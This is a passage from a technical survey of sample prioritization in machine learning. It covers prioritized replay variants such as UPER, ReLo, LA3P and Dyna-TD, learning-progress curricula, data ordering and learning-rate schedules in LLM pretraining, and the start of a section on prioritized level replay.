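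The squared TD error inside E still contains the noise, so E does not fall to zero either. Dividing by A compensates for this, because once the agent has learned the means, E/A averages about 1 on every machine and noisy machines no longer get higher priority. On the toy problem, UPER did about as well as priorities based on the true error in each estimated mean, which no real agent can observe.

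On 57 Atari games, an agent that used UPER with an ensemble of ten predictors had a higher median score throughout training than an otherwise identical agent that used TD-error priorities. Both agents had the ensemble, so the comparison isolates the effect of the priorities. UPER scored far higher in a few games, such as Asterix, and lost by smaller margins in others, such as Breakout. Each result averages only three runs. The ensemble made each iteration 12% slower on a GPU and 60% slower on a CPU.

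### Reducible loss for replay

RHO-LOSS handles noisy labels by subtracting a holdout model's loss, but a reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset from which to hold anything out. Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, use the target network instead, since DQN and similar agents already keep this older copy of the main network. Their method, ReLo, sets

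p = max(L − L_target, 0) + ε

where L and L_target are the losses of the main network and the target network on the same transition, and ε is a small constant. The only extra computation is one forward pass through the target network. The table shows how the score treats three transitions when the loss is the squared error.

| Transition | Training target | Main network's estimate | Target network's estimate | L − L_target |
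|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward of 0 or 2, mean already learnt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Learnt, then partly forgotten | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 |
| Not yet learnt | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 − 25 = 0 |

ReLo ignores the random reward, as intended, but it also ignores the last transition, which the agent could learn from. A holdout model has learnt from other data what is predictable, whereas the target network reflects only what the main network had learnt a short time ago. ReLo therefore mainly prioritizes transitions on which the main network has recently become worse. New transitions still enter the buffer with the highest priority, so the agent is likely to replay each one early.

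Sujit and colleagues built a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 2 in the far corner and a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5 near the centre. PER kept replaying the random reward and, with limited experience, failed to learn the route to the goal. Uniform replay and ReLo did better. But when Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tested a grid with noisy rewards near the start, PER still learnt faster than uniform replay, though more slowly than UPER. Noise wastes replays in both grids, but it does not always outweigh the benefit of replaying large errors.

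The Atari evidence for ReLo is weaker than the evidence for UPER. Sujit and colleagues replaced PER with ReLo in Rainbow and trained on 24 games for 2 million frames, 1% of the usual amount. ReLo scored higher in 15 games, lower in eight and tied in one. If the two methods were equally good, ReLo would still do at least this well by chance about one time in ten. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, ReLo fixed some of PER's failures. In Seaquest, DQN scored 16 with uniform replay, 6 with PER and 18 with ReLo. In Space Invaders the scores were 45, 37 and 39, so ReLo recovered little of the loss.

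### Outdated priorities and unvisited states

PER refreshes a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, which happens on average about once every 31,000 updates with DQN's settings. The agent soon corrects a priority that is too high, because it replays the transition and records the new error. A priority that is too low can persist for much longer, because the agent rarely replays the transition and so leaves its priority unchanged even if its error has grown.

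Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this delay by fitting a small network to a noisy curve that oscillates quickly on one half and slowly on the other. Error-based sampling learnt faster than uniform sampling when they refreshed every priority after every update. When they refreshed only the priorities of the sampled examples, as PER does, error-based sampling learnt worse than uniform sampling. They found a similar gap between full and partial refreshing with a DQN agent on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

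Refreshing every priority is too slow for a large buffer. It also does not help with states the agent has not visited, because the buffer does not contain them. When Pan and colleagues cut the training set for the curve to 400 examples, error-based sampling lost most of its advantage, even with fresh priorities. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the buffer missed large parts of the space early in training, with or without prioritization.

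Their method, Dyna-TD, addresses both problems with a model that predicts the next state and reward. Instead of choosing among stored transitions, it searches for states with large errors:

1. Start from a state s and repeatedly apply s ← s + a·∇ log|δ(s)| + random noise, where a is a small step size. The gradient moves the state towards larger TD errors under the current network.
2. Save the states along the way. Without the noise, the search would settle on the nearest peak. With it, states eventually appear with probability proportional to |δ|.
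3. For each saved state, choose the action that the agent would now take, and use the model to predict the result.
4. Train on a mixture of these imagined transitions and real ones.

Reaching the exact distribution takes many steps, but even 30 steps came closer to it than PER did. On four small control tasks, including Mountain Car, Dyna-TD consistently beat PER, which did not always beat uniform replay. Raising the number of updates per environment step from 10 to 30 helped Dyna-TD much more than it helped either replay method.

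These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from fresh priorities, because Dyna-TD also trains on states outside the buffer. In most of the tests on small tasks, it also had a perfect model of the environment. With a learnt model, it still outperformed both replay methods on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, though with only five runs each. Uniform replay beat PER on both robots.

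### The 50-state chain

PER can also fail because of how neural networks generalize. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a chain of 50 states. The agent starts at the left end and moves left or right, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the right end. In the prediction task, the agent moves at random and learns the value of each state under this behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value falls by about 13% with each step away from the goal, so a state 20 steps away is worth about 0.06.

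They compared uniform replay with three prioritized methods. The first was PER with its usual settings. The second, which they call Naive PER, samples in proportion to |δ| without an exponent, importance weights or uniform draws. The third, expected PER (EPER), trains an extra predictor to estimate each state's average TD error and uses the size of that average as the priority. If a game ends with a reward of 0 or 2, then once the last state's value is correct, its errors of +1 and −1 average to 0 and EPER stops favouring it.

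When the agent stored each state's value separately in a table, it learnt faster with all three prioritized methods than with uniform replay. Naive PER concentrated on the final transition, then on the ones before it, the same backward order that prioritized sweeping produces.

When a network with two layers of 32 units replaced the table, naive PER's error rose early in training before it fell to the level of the other prioritized methods. PER and EPER avoided this spike, but their lead over uniform replay was smaller than with the table.

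Panahi and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as the cause. Repeated updates on the final transition change one entry in a table, but in a network they also raise the estimates for other states, whose values should mostly be close to zero. Those inflated estimates then enter the training targets of the preceding states, so the overestimation spreads along the chain and creates new TD errors, which lead to more replay.

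To test this, they calculated the targets with a separate target network and varied how often it copied the main network. Copying every 100 updates instead of every update made the spike smaller, and copying every 500 made it smaller still. At 500, the learnt values developed much as they had in the table. This supports the explanation, because a target network that rarely changes interrupts the loop. But infrequent copying also slows the spread of reward information along the chain, which prioritization is supposed to speed up, and the remaining advantage over uniform replay was small.

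### Control tasks and the role of noise

The advantage disappeared when the agent had to choose its own actions. In the tabular version of the chain, PER did about as well as uniform replay, Naive PER took longer to find a near-optimal route, and EPER did poorly. With neural networks, the differences between methods were within the uncertainty of the results, even with 50 runs per method.

Panahi and colleagues then tested the methods on Mountain Car, two other classic control tasks and Cliffworld, a grid with a large penalty for stepping off a cliff. They ran each method at its best learning rate with 100 new random seeds. No prioritized variant learnt faster than uniform replay on any of the four tasks.

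They also tried to fix the sampling itself. Preventing the same transition from appearing twice in a mini-batch helped in the tabular chain, as did recomputing all priorities every 10 steps, though only slightly in the prediction task. Neither change gave a clear benefit with neural networks. On Mountain Car, combining the two changes did not beat uniform replay, which seems to conflict with the benefit Pan and colleagues found from refreshing all priorities. Network size may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues deliberately used layers of only 16 units, so that each update would change the values of many other states and priorities would go out of date sooner, while the later study used layers of 64 units.

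The EPER results suggest that noise is not the main reason prioritization fails with neural networks. When Panahi and colleagues added noise to the final reward in the chain, it hurt Naive PER most, EPER less and PER least. If noise were the main problem, averaging it out should have made EPER better than uniform replay, but EPER had no consistent advantage in the control tasks. It was, however, more stable in Cliffworld, where the performance of the other methods sometimes collapsed. The early spike also appeared in a chain with a fixed reward, and a slower target network reduced the spike without removing any noise.

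This suggests that a better noise filter would solve only part of the problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because EPER has to learn the average errors, and poor estimates early in training could cancel the benefit.

### When the critic misleads the actor

DQN chooses an action by comparing the values of all available actions. A robot that can set each motor to any strength has infinitely many actions, so agents for such tasks usually have two networks. The critic estimates the value of an action, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values. Both networks usually train on the same replayed transitions.

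Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that PER therefore trains the actor where the critic is least reliable. If Q is the critic's estimate and Q_true the correct value, and randomness plays no role, the TD error is

δ = [Q_true(s, a) − Q(s, a)] + γ·[Q(s′, a′) − Q_true(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A large TD error means that the critic is badly wrong about at least one of the two states.

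Suppose braking is worth 3 and accelerating is worth 1, but the critic's estimate for accelerating is 6. If its estimate for the next state is correct, the TD error for accelerating is −5, so PER replays the transition often. This helps correct the critic's estimate, but until that estimate falls, each replay also pushes the actor towards accelerating.

Large errors can mislead the actor, but they don't always. If the critic overrated every action in a state by 5, the TD error would be large, but the actor would still learn the right choice. Errors in the two states can also cancel out, so a small TD error does not guarantee an accurate critic.

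The proposed remedy, LA3P, gives the actor and critic partly different data. Half of each batch is a uniform sample on which both train, because the critic evaluates the actor's choices and training can become unstable if the two never learn from the same transitions. For the other half, the critic samples in proportion to the priorities from LAP, the version of PER that corrects the loss function, and the actor samples in proportion to their inverse. For example, if three transitions have errors of 0.5, 1 and 32 and α = 0.4, their LAP priorities are 1, 1 and 4. The critic then draws the third transition 67% of the time, and the actor draws it 11% of the time.

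Saglam and colleagues trained simulated robots for a million steps, with ten runs per method. The table gives average final scores with TD3 as the underlying algorithm.

| Task | Uniform | PER | LAP | LA3P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,029 | 4,104 | 4,653 | 5,197 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,825 | 7,035 | 10,053 | 11,225 |
| Hopper | 2,857 | 2,802 | 3,146 | 3,563 |
| Humanoid | 4,802 | 4,916 | 4,998 | 5,131 |
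| Walker2d | 3,312 | 3,221 | 3,700 | 4,777 |

PER made little difference on most of these tasks, and LA3P had the highest average on all five. However, some baselines scored lower than in their original papers, which the researchers attribute to random variation.

Tests of LA3P's components leave the explanation for its results uncertain. Without the LAP correction, LA3P scored below uniform replay on all four tasks tested, and its HalfCheetah score fell to 4,580. Removing the uniform half did much less harm. The researchers never removed the inverse sampling for the actor, the part that follows from their theory. LA3P's lead over LAP could therefore come partly from mixing in uniform samples.

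### Replaying each transition the right number of times

Uniform replay can also be improved without priorities. Most replay buffers draw each transition independently, so the number of times a transition is replayed varies by chance. In DQN, a transition is replayed eight times on average, but about one in ten is replayed four times or fewer and another one in ten is replayed twelve times or more.

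*Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) removes most of this variation by shuffling the buffer positions and working through the shuffled list, as is usual with a fixed dataset. New transitions overwrite old ones in place, so the list stays valid as the buffer's contents change. Once DQN's buffer is full, each transition would be replayed seven to nine times. The method has no settings to tune and adds almost no computation.

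A second version works with priorities. For each transition, it tracks the actual number of replays and the number expected from its priority. If the actual count is higher, the method blocks the transition until the expected count catches up. With fixed priorities of 1, 0.5 and 2, seven draws always select the three transitions two, one and four times. The method must update the expected count of every transition in the buffer for each batch, so it needs a graphics processor to run efficiently.

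Fujita tested both versions on ten Atari games with ten runs each. The uniform version raised the average score in nine games with DQN and in eight with C51, an agent that predicts the distribution of returns. Two of the gains with DQN and five with C51 were statistically significant, as was one of the two drops with C51. With Double DQN and LAP priorities, reshuffling raised the score in eight games, but only one gain was significant. Preventing duplicates only within a mini-batch did not help C51, which is unsurprising because 32 draws from a million transitions rarely repeat.

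These gains are modest, and the experiments do not compare uniform with prioritized replay. But they show that some of ordinary replay's inefficiency comes from uneven sampling, which an agent can fix without judging which transitions are valuable.

### Why the original Atari results were better

Schaul and colleagues expected prioritized replay to be generally useful without careful tuning for each problem. Their Atari results supported this, but the later tests on small control tasks and simulated robots did not.

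Some of the disagreement may come from tuning and chance. The original comparison used unequal learning rates and single runs, while Panahi and colleagues tuned every method and ran each many times. But this cannot easily explain why removing PER also hurt Rainbow, where neither version had a learning-rate advantage.

DQN also differs from the other agents in ways that protect it from several of these failures. It has no actor that a critic's errors could degrade. Clipping its TD errors limits the priority of noisy transitions, and its slowly changing target network should dampen the feedback loop seen in the chain. The rare rewards in many Atari games may also make prioritization more useful. Rare rewards are not enough on their own, however, because the chain has only one reward and prioritization did not help the agents that had to find it.

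The amount of replay may matter more than any of these. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, define replay volume as the number of transitions an agent replays per environment step. They varied it on 13 simulated humanoid tasks by changing the batch size and the number of updates per step. A sampler that favours recent transitions was clearly better than uniform replay at low volumes, but no better at high volumes, where uniform replay already used the recent transitions many times. PER followed a similar trend.

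This fits much of the earlier evidence. DQN replays 8 transitions per step. The control agents of Panahi and colleagues replayed 64, so even a low-priority transition had many chances to be replayed. In the chain, they saw a clear benefit of prioritization for control only with small batches. Ape-X, which depends heavily on its priorities, replays fewer transitions than it collects. Comparisons between these studies are indirect because their tasks and networks also differ, but the humanoid experiment changed only the amount of replay.

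Korniak and colleagues also found that learning efficiency depends on how widely a sampler spreads its draws. They compared three samplers that replayed equally recent transitions on average. The one whose sampling probability rises smoothly from the oldest transition to the newest improved learning efficiency by 12.9% over uniform replay from a buffer of a million transitions. Sampling uniformly from only the latest 300,000 or so improved it by 4.6%. The sampler that concentrated its draws most reduced it by 41.4%. In other tests at low replay volumes, the smooth sampler learnt more efficiently than PER. It also ran faster, because it has no priorities to update.

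Recency is an imperfect proxy for a transition's value, since an agent may already predict its newest transitions well. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) therefore combines recency with TD error in "faded" PER. Of two transitions with the same TD error, the older one is always less likely to be replayed, but an old transition with a large error can still be more likely to be replayed than a new one with a small error.

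## Automated curricula that choose tasks by learning progress

### Easy-to-hard orders and self-paced learning

A curriculum determines what the learner practises next, unlike replay, which selects from the agent's past experiences. In the oldest curricula, a person fixes the order of tasks in advance, from easy to hard. Jeffrey Elman argued in *The importance of starting small* (1993) that progressively harder tasks could greatly speed up a neural network's training. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009 as curriculum learning.

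*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the usual form of a curriculum for labelled data. A scoring function rates the difficulty of every example before training starts, and a pacing function sets how many of the easiest examples are available at each step. For example, training might start with the easiest 20% and add the rest steadily until halfway through. Each mini-batch is drawn uniformly from the available examples.

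Self-paced learning, which Pawan Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2010, measures an example's difficulty by the model's current loss instead of a fixed rating. The model trains only on examples whose loss is below a threshold, which rises over time. With three examples whose losses are 0.2, 0.9 and 3.0, a threshold of 0.5 admits only the first and a threshold of 1 admits the first two. This is the opposite of selecting examples with a high loss. It keeps most mislabelled examples out for a long time, but the model trains early on examples that it already predicts fairly well.

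Designers often lack the knowledge to order tasks well by hand. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, point out that the designer must rank the tasks by difficulty and decide what score counts as mastery of each. The designer must also keep mixing in earlier tasks so that the model does not forget them, and it is hard to find the right mix. Graves and colleagues add that a ranking may not exist, because tasks can be difficult in several different ways. For example, copying a long sequence once and copying a short one ten times are both hard, but neither is obviously the one to teach first.

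### Tasks as arms of a bandit

Graves and colleagues let an algorithm choose the order of tasks during training. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and sees only the payout of the arm they pull. Each arm is a task, and the payout is learning progress. The payouts change over time (the problem is "non-stationary") because the model stops making progress on a task once it has learnt it.

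Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from the current probabilities.
2. Train the network on a batch from that task.
3. Measure the progress and divide it by the processing time.
4. Rescale the result to a reward r between −1 and 1.
5. Update the weights that determine the probabilities.

The algorithm must rescale progress because raw values can shrink a thousandfold during training. It maps the 20th percentile of past values to −1 and the 80th to 1, and clips anything outside that range. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5, raw progress of 0.4 becomes a reward of 0.5.

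The bandit algorithm, Exp3.S, keeps a weight w_i for each of the N tasks and draws task i with probability

π(i) = (1 − ε)·e^(w_i)/Σ e^(w_j) + ε/N

With ε = 0.05, 5% of the draws are uniform. Only the chosen task receives a reward, and the algorithm divides that reward by the task's probability to get an adjusted reward r̃. This works like an importance weight. All other tasks have r̃ = 0. The new weight is

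w_i ← ln[(1 − α)·e^(w_i + η·r̃_i) + α/(N − 1)·Σ e^(w_j + η·r̃_j)]

where the sum runs over the other tasks and η is a step size. With α = 0, each weight would simply add up all the task's past rewards, so a task that paid well early on would stay ahead long after the model had learnt it. A positive α passes some of the leader's advantage to the others. Suppose two tasks have weights of 5 and 0, α is 0.01 and the reward is zero. The update barely changes the first weight but raises the second from 0 to 0.9, so the second task can catch up quickly if it starts to pay.

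### Measuring learning progress

The algorithm needs a number for how much the network has just learnt. Graves and colleagues compared several, including these:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Fall in the loss on the batch that the network has just trained on |
| Gradient prediction gain | Squared length of the gradient, which approximates prediction gain |
| Self prediction gain | Fall in the loss on a fresh batch from the same task |
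| Mean prediction gain | Fall in the loss on a batch from a randomly chosen task |
| Complexity gain | Increase in the information that the network's parameters hold |

Prediction gain takes only one extra forward pass, but it favours noisy tasks. For a small step with learning rate η, the true expected progress on a task is η times the squared length of the average gradient. The expected prediction gain is η times the average squared length of the individual gradients, which equals

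true progress + η·(variance of the gradients)

If a task's gradients are +1 and −1 with equal probability, they average 0 and the network learns nothing. But each step still lowers the loss on the batch used to compute it, so prediction gain is η every time. Self prediction gain removes this bias by measuring the change in loss on a second batch from the same task, which the step is as likely to raise as to lower. But using a second random batch makes each measurement noisier.

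Complexity gain is based on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data using it. Extra complexity is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. A network trained on this principle should therefore become more complex when it learns from patterns than when it learns from noise. To measure complexity, the researchers trained networks that keep a probability distribution over their parameters and tracked how far it moved from a simple starting distribution. For ordinary networks, they also tried the change in the squared length of the parameter vector as a rough substitute.

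### Three tests against uniform sampling

Graves and colleagues first tested whether the signals steer training towards structure rather than noise. They generated text with 11 statistical models of the King James Bible, ranging from one that ignored context to one that predicted each character from a long run of preceding ones. With most of the complexity signals, the curriculum moved quickly to the most structured text. With the loss-based signals, it moved there more slowly and at first sampled simpler text more often. Training directly on the most structured text was the fastest way to learn it, so no curriculum was necessary.

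In the second test, a network had to read a random sequence and output it a given number of times. Lengths and repeats both ran from 1 to 13, which gave 169 tasks, and the hardest was the target. A network trained only on the target learnt nothing. When the bandit chose tasks using a gradient-based estimate of complexity gain, the network solved the target about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. The bandit first concentrated on short sequences with many repeats and then on long ones with few, an order that few designers would have chosen. Prediction gain was somewhat faster than uniform sampling, but gradient prediction gain and the signals based on parameter length were much slower. One of those slower signals had clearly favoured structure in the Bible test, so success in that test did not guarantee faster learning.

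The third test used bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple reasoning question. With prediction gain, the network learnt faster than with uniform sampling and completed more of the tasks (fewer than 5% of questions wrong). The curriculum also moved from questions that need one supporting fact to those that need three, although this order was not built in. Self prediction gain had a smaller advantage over uniform sampling, so the lower noise of prediction gain seems to have mattered more here than its bias. Complexity gain was faster than uniform sampling at first but slightly worse later, and the remaining signals matched uniform sampling or did worse.

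Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suggest that it contains a hidden curriculum, because the tasks on which the network is improving fastest produce the gradients that dominate each update. Uniform sampling still wastes steps on the other tasks, but those steps do little harm. A bandit can therefore save at most those steps, and one with a poor progress signal can easily waste more steps than uniform sampling does.

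### Teacher-student curriculum learning

Matiisen and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and also applied it to reinforcement learning. An algorithm called the teacher chooses tasks for the model, the student, and sees only its scores. The reward r for choosing a task is the change in the student's score since it last practised that task. The teacher keeps a running average Q for each task:

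Q ← α·r + (1 − α)·Q

The teacher then favours tasks with a high absolute value |Q|, so a task becomes more likely to be chosen whether its score is rising or falling. Favouring the highest Q would select the tasks where the student is improving fastest, but it would avoid those the student is forgetting, because a falling score makes Q negative. Students often get worse at old tasks when they concentrate on a new one. Using |Q| instead of Q improved almost every version that the researchers tested.

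Other versions differ in how they estimate progress. One has the student practise the chosen task several times in a row and fits a straight line to the scores. Another fits the line to the last few scores on each task, whenever they occurred. A third stores recent rewards, draws one at random for each task and picks the task with the highest draw, which removes the need to tune how much the teacher explores. No version was best in every experiment. Algorithms from the same family as Exp3 did poorly. Matiisen and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms making no assumptions about how payouts change, whereas learning progress usually changes smoothly.

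In the first experiments, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. When both numbers had the same maximum length, the teacher beat uniform sampling and the best known hand-made curriculum. When the two lengths varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive.

The second set of experiments used mazes in the video game Minecraft, ranging from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, and one trained uniformly on all five stages learnt slowly. The teacher did about as well as a curriculum whose stage lengths the researchers had tuned by hand. It needed no such tuning, although people still had to design the five stages. Each result in both sets comes from only three runs.

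### A worked example with three tasks

Suppose a student has mastered one task, cannot learn a second and is improving on a third. Each task's Q starts at 0. After each round of practice, the teacher measures all three scores, updates each Q with α = 0.5 and sets each task's probability in proportion to e^(|Q|/0.05).

| After round | Scores (mastered, impossible, improving) | Mastered | Impossible | Improving |
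|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95, 0, 0.10 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.95, 0, 0.20 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.95, 0, 0.40 | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.75, 0, 0.60 | 22% | 3% | 75% |

In the first two rounds, most of the practice shifts to the improving task. A rule based on low scores would have favoured the impossible task. The student has hardly practised the mastered task, and in round 3 its score on that task drops to 0.75. The task's Q falls to −0.10, and using the absolute value of Q raises the probability of choosing the task to 22%. With the signed value, the probability would have been 0.5%.

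Noise in the scores can look like progress. Suppose the impossible task is to predict coin tosses, with ten tosses per round. The student's true score is always 0.5, but two successive measurements differ by 0.18 on average, almost as much as the real progress of 0.20 per round on the third task. If the measured score held steady for two rounds and then rose by luck from 0.5 to 0.7 in round 3, the impossible task would get 18% of the practice instead of 3%. Averaging the changes before taking the absolute value helps, because a fall usually follows a lucky rise. Using ten times as many tosses per round reduces the average difference to about 0.06. Fitting a line to many past scores also smooths out the noise, but it responds more slowly when the student starts or stops improving.

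*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports both kinds of delay in a teacher that fits such lines. The agent had to learn to unlock a door, then to fetch an object behind it, and then to do so with the door blocked. Early on, before it could unlock the door, the agent spent 66% of its time on the two harder tasks. Uniform sampling would give about the same share, and a teacher has no basis for preferring any task while every score is zero. At around 500,000 steps, the agent had learnt the two easier tasks but still spent 90% of its time on them. The paper's method gives practice to tasks that the agent is ready for, but it requires an ordering of the tasks as input, which is some of the knowledge that automated curricula were meant to replace.

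### Continuous ranges of tasks

A list of tasks is too limited when a program can generate endless variations. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) trained simulated walkers on tracks with stumps of any height and spacing. Their teacher algorithm, ALP-GMM, measures progress as the absolute difference between the return on each new track and the return on the most similar earlier one. It then groups recent tracks into clusters and samples new ones mostly from the clusters with the most progress. It chooses one track in five at random to discover new areas.

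Most of the tracks were impossible for a walker with short legs. After 20 million steps of training with ALP-GMM, it had mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, significantly more than after training on random tracks. A hand-made curriculum reached over 20%, because its designers knew where the easy tracks were. With the ordinary walker, the hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps but then declined, and ALP-GMM finished highest. Learning progress is therefore most useful when expert knowledge is missing or no longer fits the learner.

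ALP-GMM takes time to find the tasks where learning progress is high, and it starts over with each new learner. Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020) shorten this search in *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* by giving each new learner a short test and reusing the curriculum of a successful earlier learner with similar results. Other methods choose environments by regret or current success rate instead of learning progress.

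### Does the order of examples matter?

Ordering a fixed set of labelled images by difficulty usually doesn't improve training. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to compare easy-first, hard-first and random orders. They rated an image as easier if networks that had not trained on it predicted its label more consistently. In all three orders, the available dataset grew over time according to one of 180 pacing functions. Comparing the easy-first order with the random order therefore separates the effect of starting with easy images from the effect of starting with a small dataset.

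On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many curricula beat the average of ordinary training runs, but the best of 180 settings would beat an average by luck alone. The researchers therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. No order or pacing function significantly beat this baseline.

One reason may be that networks already learn examples in a certain order without a curriculum. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, networks learnt the CIFAR-10 images in broadly similar orders, especially within the same family of architectures. This fits Graves and colleagues' suspicion that uniform sampling contains a hidden curriculum.

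Order did matter when training was very short or when some labels were wrong. Easy-first training helped when the researchers cut training to about five passes through the data, and helped more at one pass. At one pass, a growing dataset in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of images. When the researchers scrambled 20–80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, easy-first training performed best by a wide margin. With 20% and 60% noise, however, the best pacing functions never introduced the noisy examples, so the curriculum worked as a filter, much as RHO-LOSS does, and the order of the remaining images mattered little. Hard-first training helped in neither condition. Tests on photographs of food, including a set with naturally occurring label errors, showed the same pattern.

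### Ordering text for language models

Language model pretraining meets both conditions, since models often see each document only once and web text is noisy. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models, most of them with 0.5 billion parameters, on text sorted from easy to hard. Sorting by vocabulary variety raised the best average score 1.8% above random order, with 18% fewer steps, but most of that lead disappeared by the end of training. The order worked better as a warm-up. Models that trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and then 10 billion shuffled ones finished up to 3.5% ahead of models that saw only shuffled text.

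The researchers also trained new models on a shuffled version of the text that the sorted models had seen before reaching their best scores. The new models beat the random baseline but not the sorted models, so both filtering and order contributed. However, all the runs used a fixed learning rate, while most developers lower the rate during pretraining.

Developers often save their best data for last, so that later text does not overwrite what the model learnt from it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning rate acts as a hidden weight on every example, because it scales each update. In their standard schedule, the rate falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the last and best documents get about 1/300 of the weight of earlier ones.

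The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens sorted by a quality score. At a constant learning rate, putting the best data last gave a much lower validation loss than random order. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value, and it almost vanished under standard schedules. But a constant rate leaves the final parameters noisy, so they averaged the last six saved versions of the model, which removes much of the noise without shrinking the updates. The table gives average benchmark scores.

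| Learning rate | Random order | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaging of saved models | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The best combination beat the strongest random-order result by only 0.4 points. The gain was 1.2 points when good data were scarce, and more than 1.6 when the researchers combined averaging with a mild decay to about a third of the peak learning rate. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on a budget of about $5,000, describes using the sorted order with a constant final learning rate and averaging.

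*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) confirms in more than 250 runs that the best data schedule depends on the learning rate schedule. The models first trained on web text and then on a mixture of web text and a fixed amount of mathematics. If mathematics makes up 10% of the second phase, for example, the developer can put it all in the last 10% of the steps or mix it half and half with web text over the last 20%. Mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the phase, but training on mathematics alone at the end gave a lower loss when the rate was constant. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10–40% of the steps that included mathematics.

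Another solution is to change the batch size. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce it when the good data arrive, so that the same tokens produce more updates, and increase it at the end to suppress noise. This raised the average accuracy of a 15-billion-parameter model by 1.7 points over a schedule with a late learning-rate decay.

If a developer keeps a standard learning-rate decay, the best data may belong before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests this by inserting the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each training run. The best position was where the finished model had the lowest loss on the batches it had seen at that point, which could be well before the end. The paper also shows how to predict that position before training.

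Evidence for sorting by difficulty is weaker. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares sorted and randomly ordered text in two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. The sorted run predicted code far better and mathematics slightly better, but did somewhat worse on three general benchmarks. The sorting applied only to ordinary prose, and the sorted run also left out documents with extreme scores, so the order may not explain the gain on code. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic measures and finds that differences in training stability narrow as models grow. In these runs, sorting by difficulty changed when the models saw each source, such as code or web pages, so the results cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order.

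## Automated curricula that choose environments by regret or learnability

### Endless levels

Many simulators can generate unlimited new environments. A maze generator, for example, turns each random seed into a different arrangement of walls, start and goal. Researchers call each environment a level and each attempt at one an episode. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, should also work on levels it has never seen.

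The baseline is domain randomization, which samples levels uniformly from the generator. Many of these levels are trivial or impossible, so the agent learns little from them. Teachers based on learning progress compare an agent's scores on the same task over time, which is difficult when most levels appear only once. Regret and learnability scores instead use the agent's current performance on a level to estimate how much it could still improve.

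Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "unsupervised environment design" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm sets them during training.

### Prioritized level replay

The simplest approach keeps the random generator and chooses which of its levels the agent should play again. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced this method, known as PLR. At the start of each episode, PLR picks either a new level or one the agent has already played. After the episode, it gives the level a score based on the agent's value errors:

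S = (1/T)·Σ |A_t|

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

Here T is the number of steps, δ_t is the TD error at step t, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, A_t is the return the agent received from step t onwards minus the return it had predicted.

The researchers expected this score to be highest on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its value errors are large. The errors are small on levels it has mastered and on levels that are much too hard, where it always fails and learns to predict failure.

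PLR replays a level with probability

P = (1 − ρ)·P_score + ρ·P_stale

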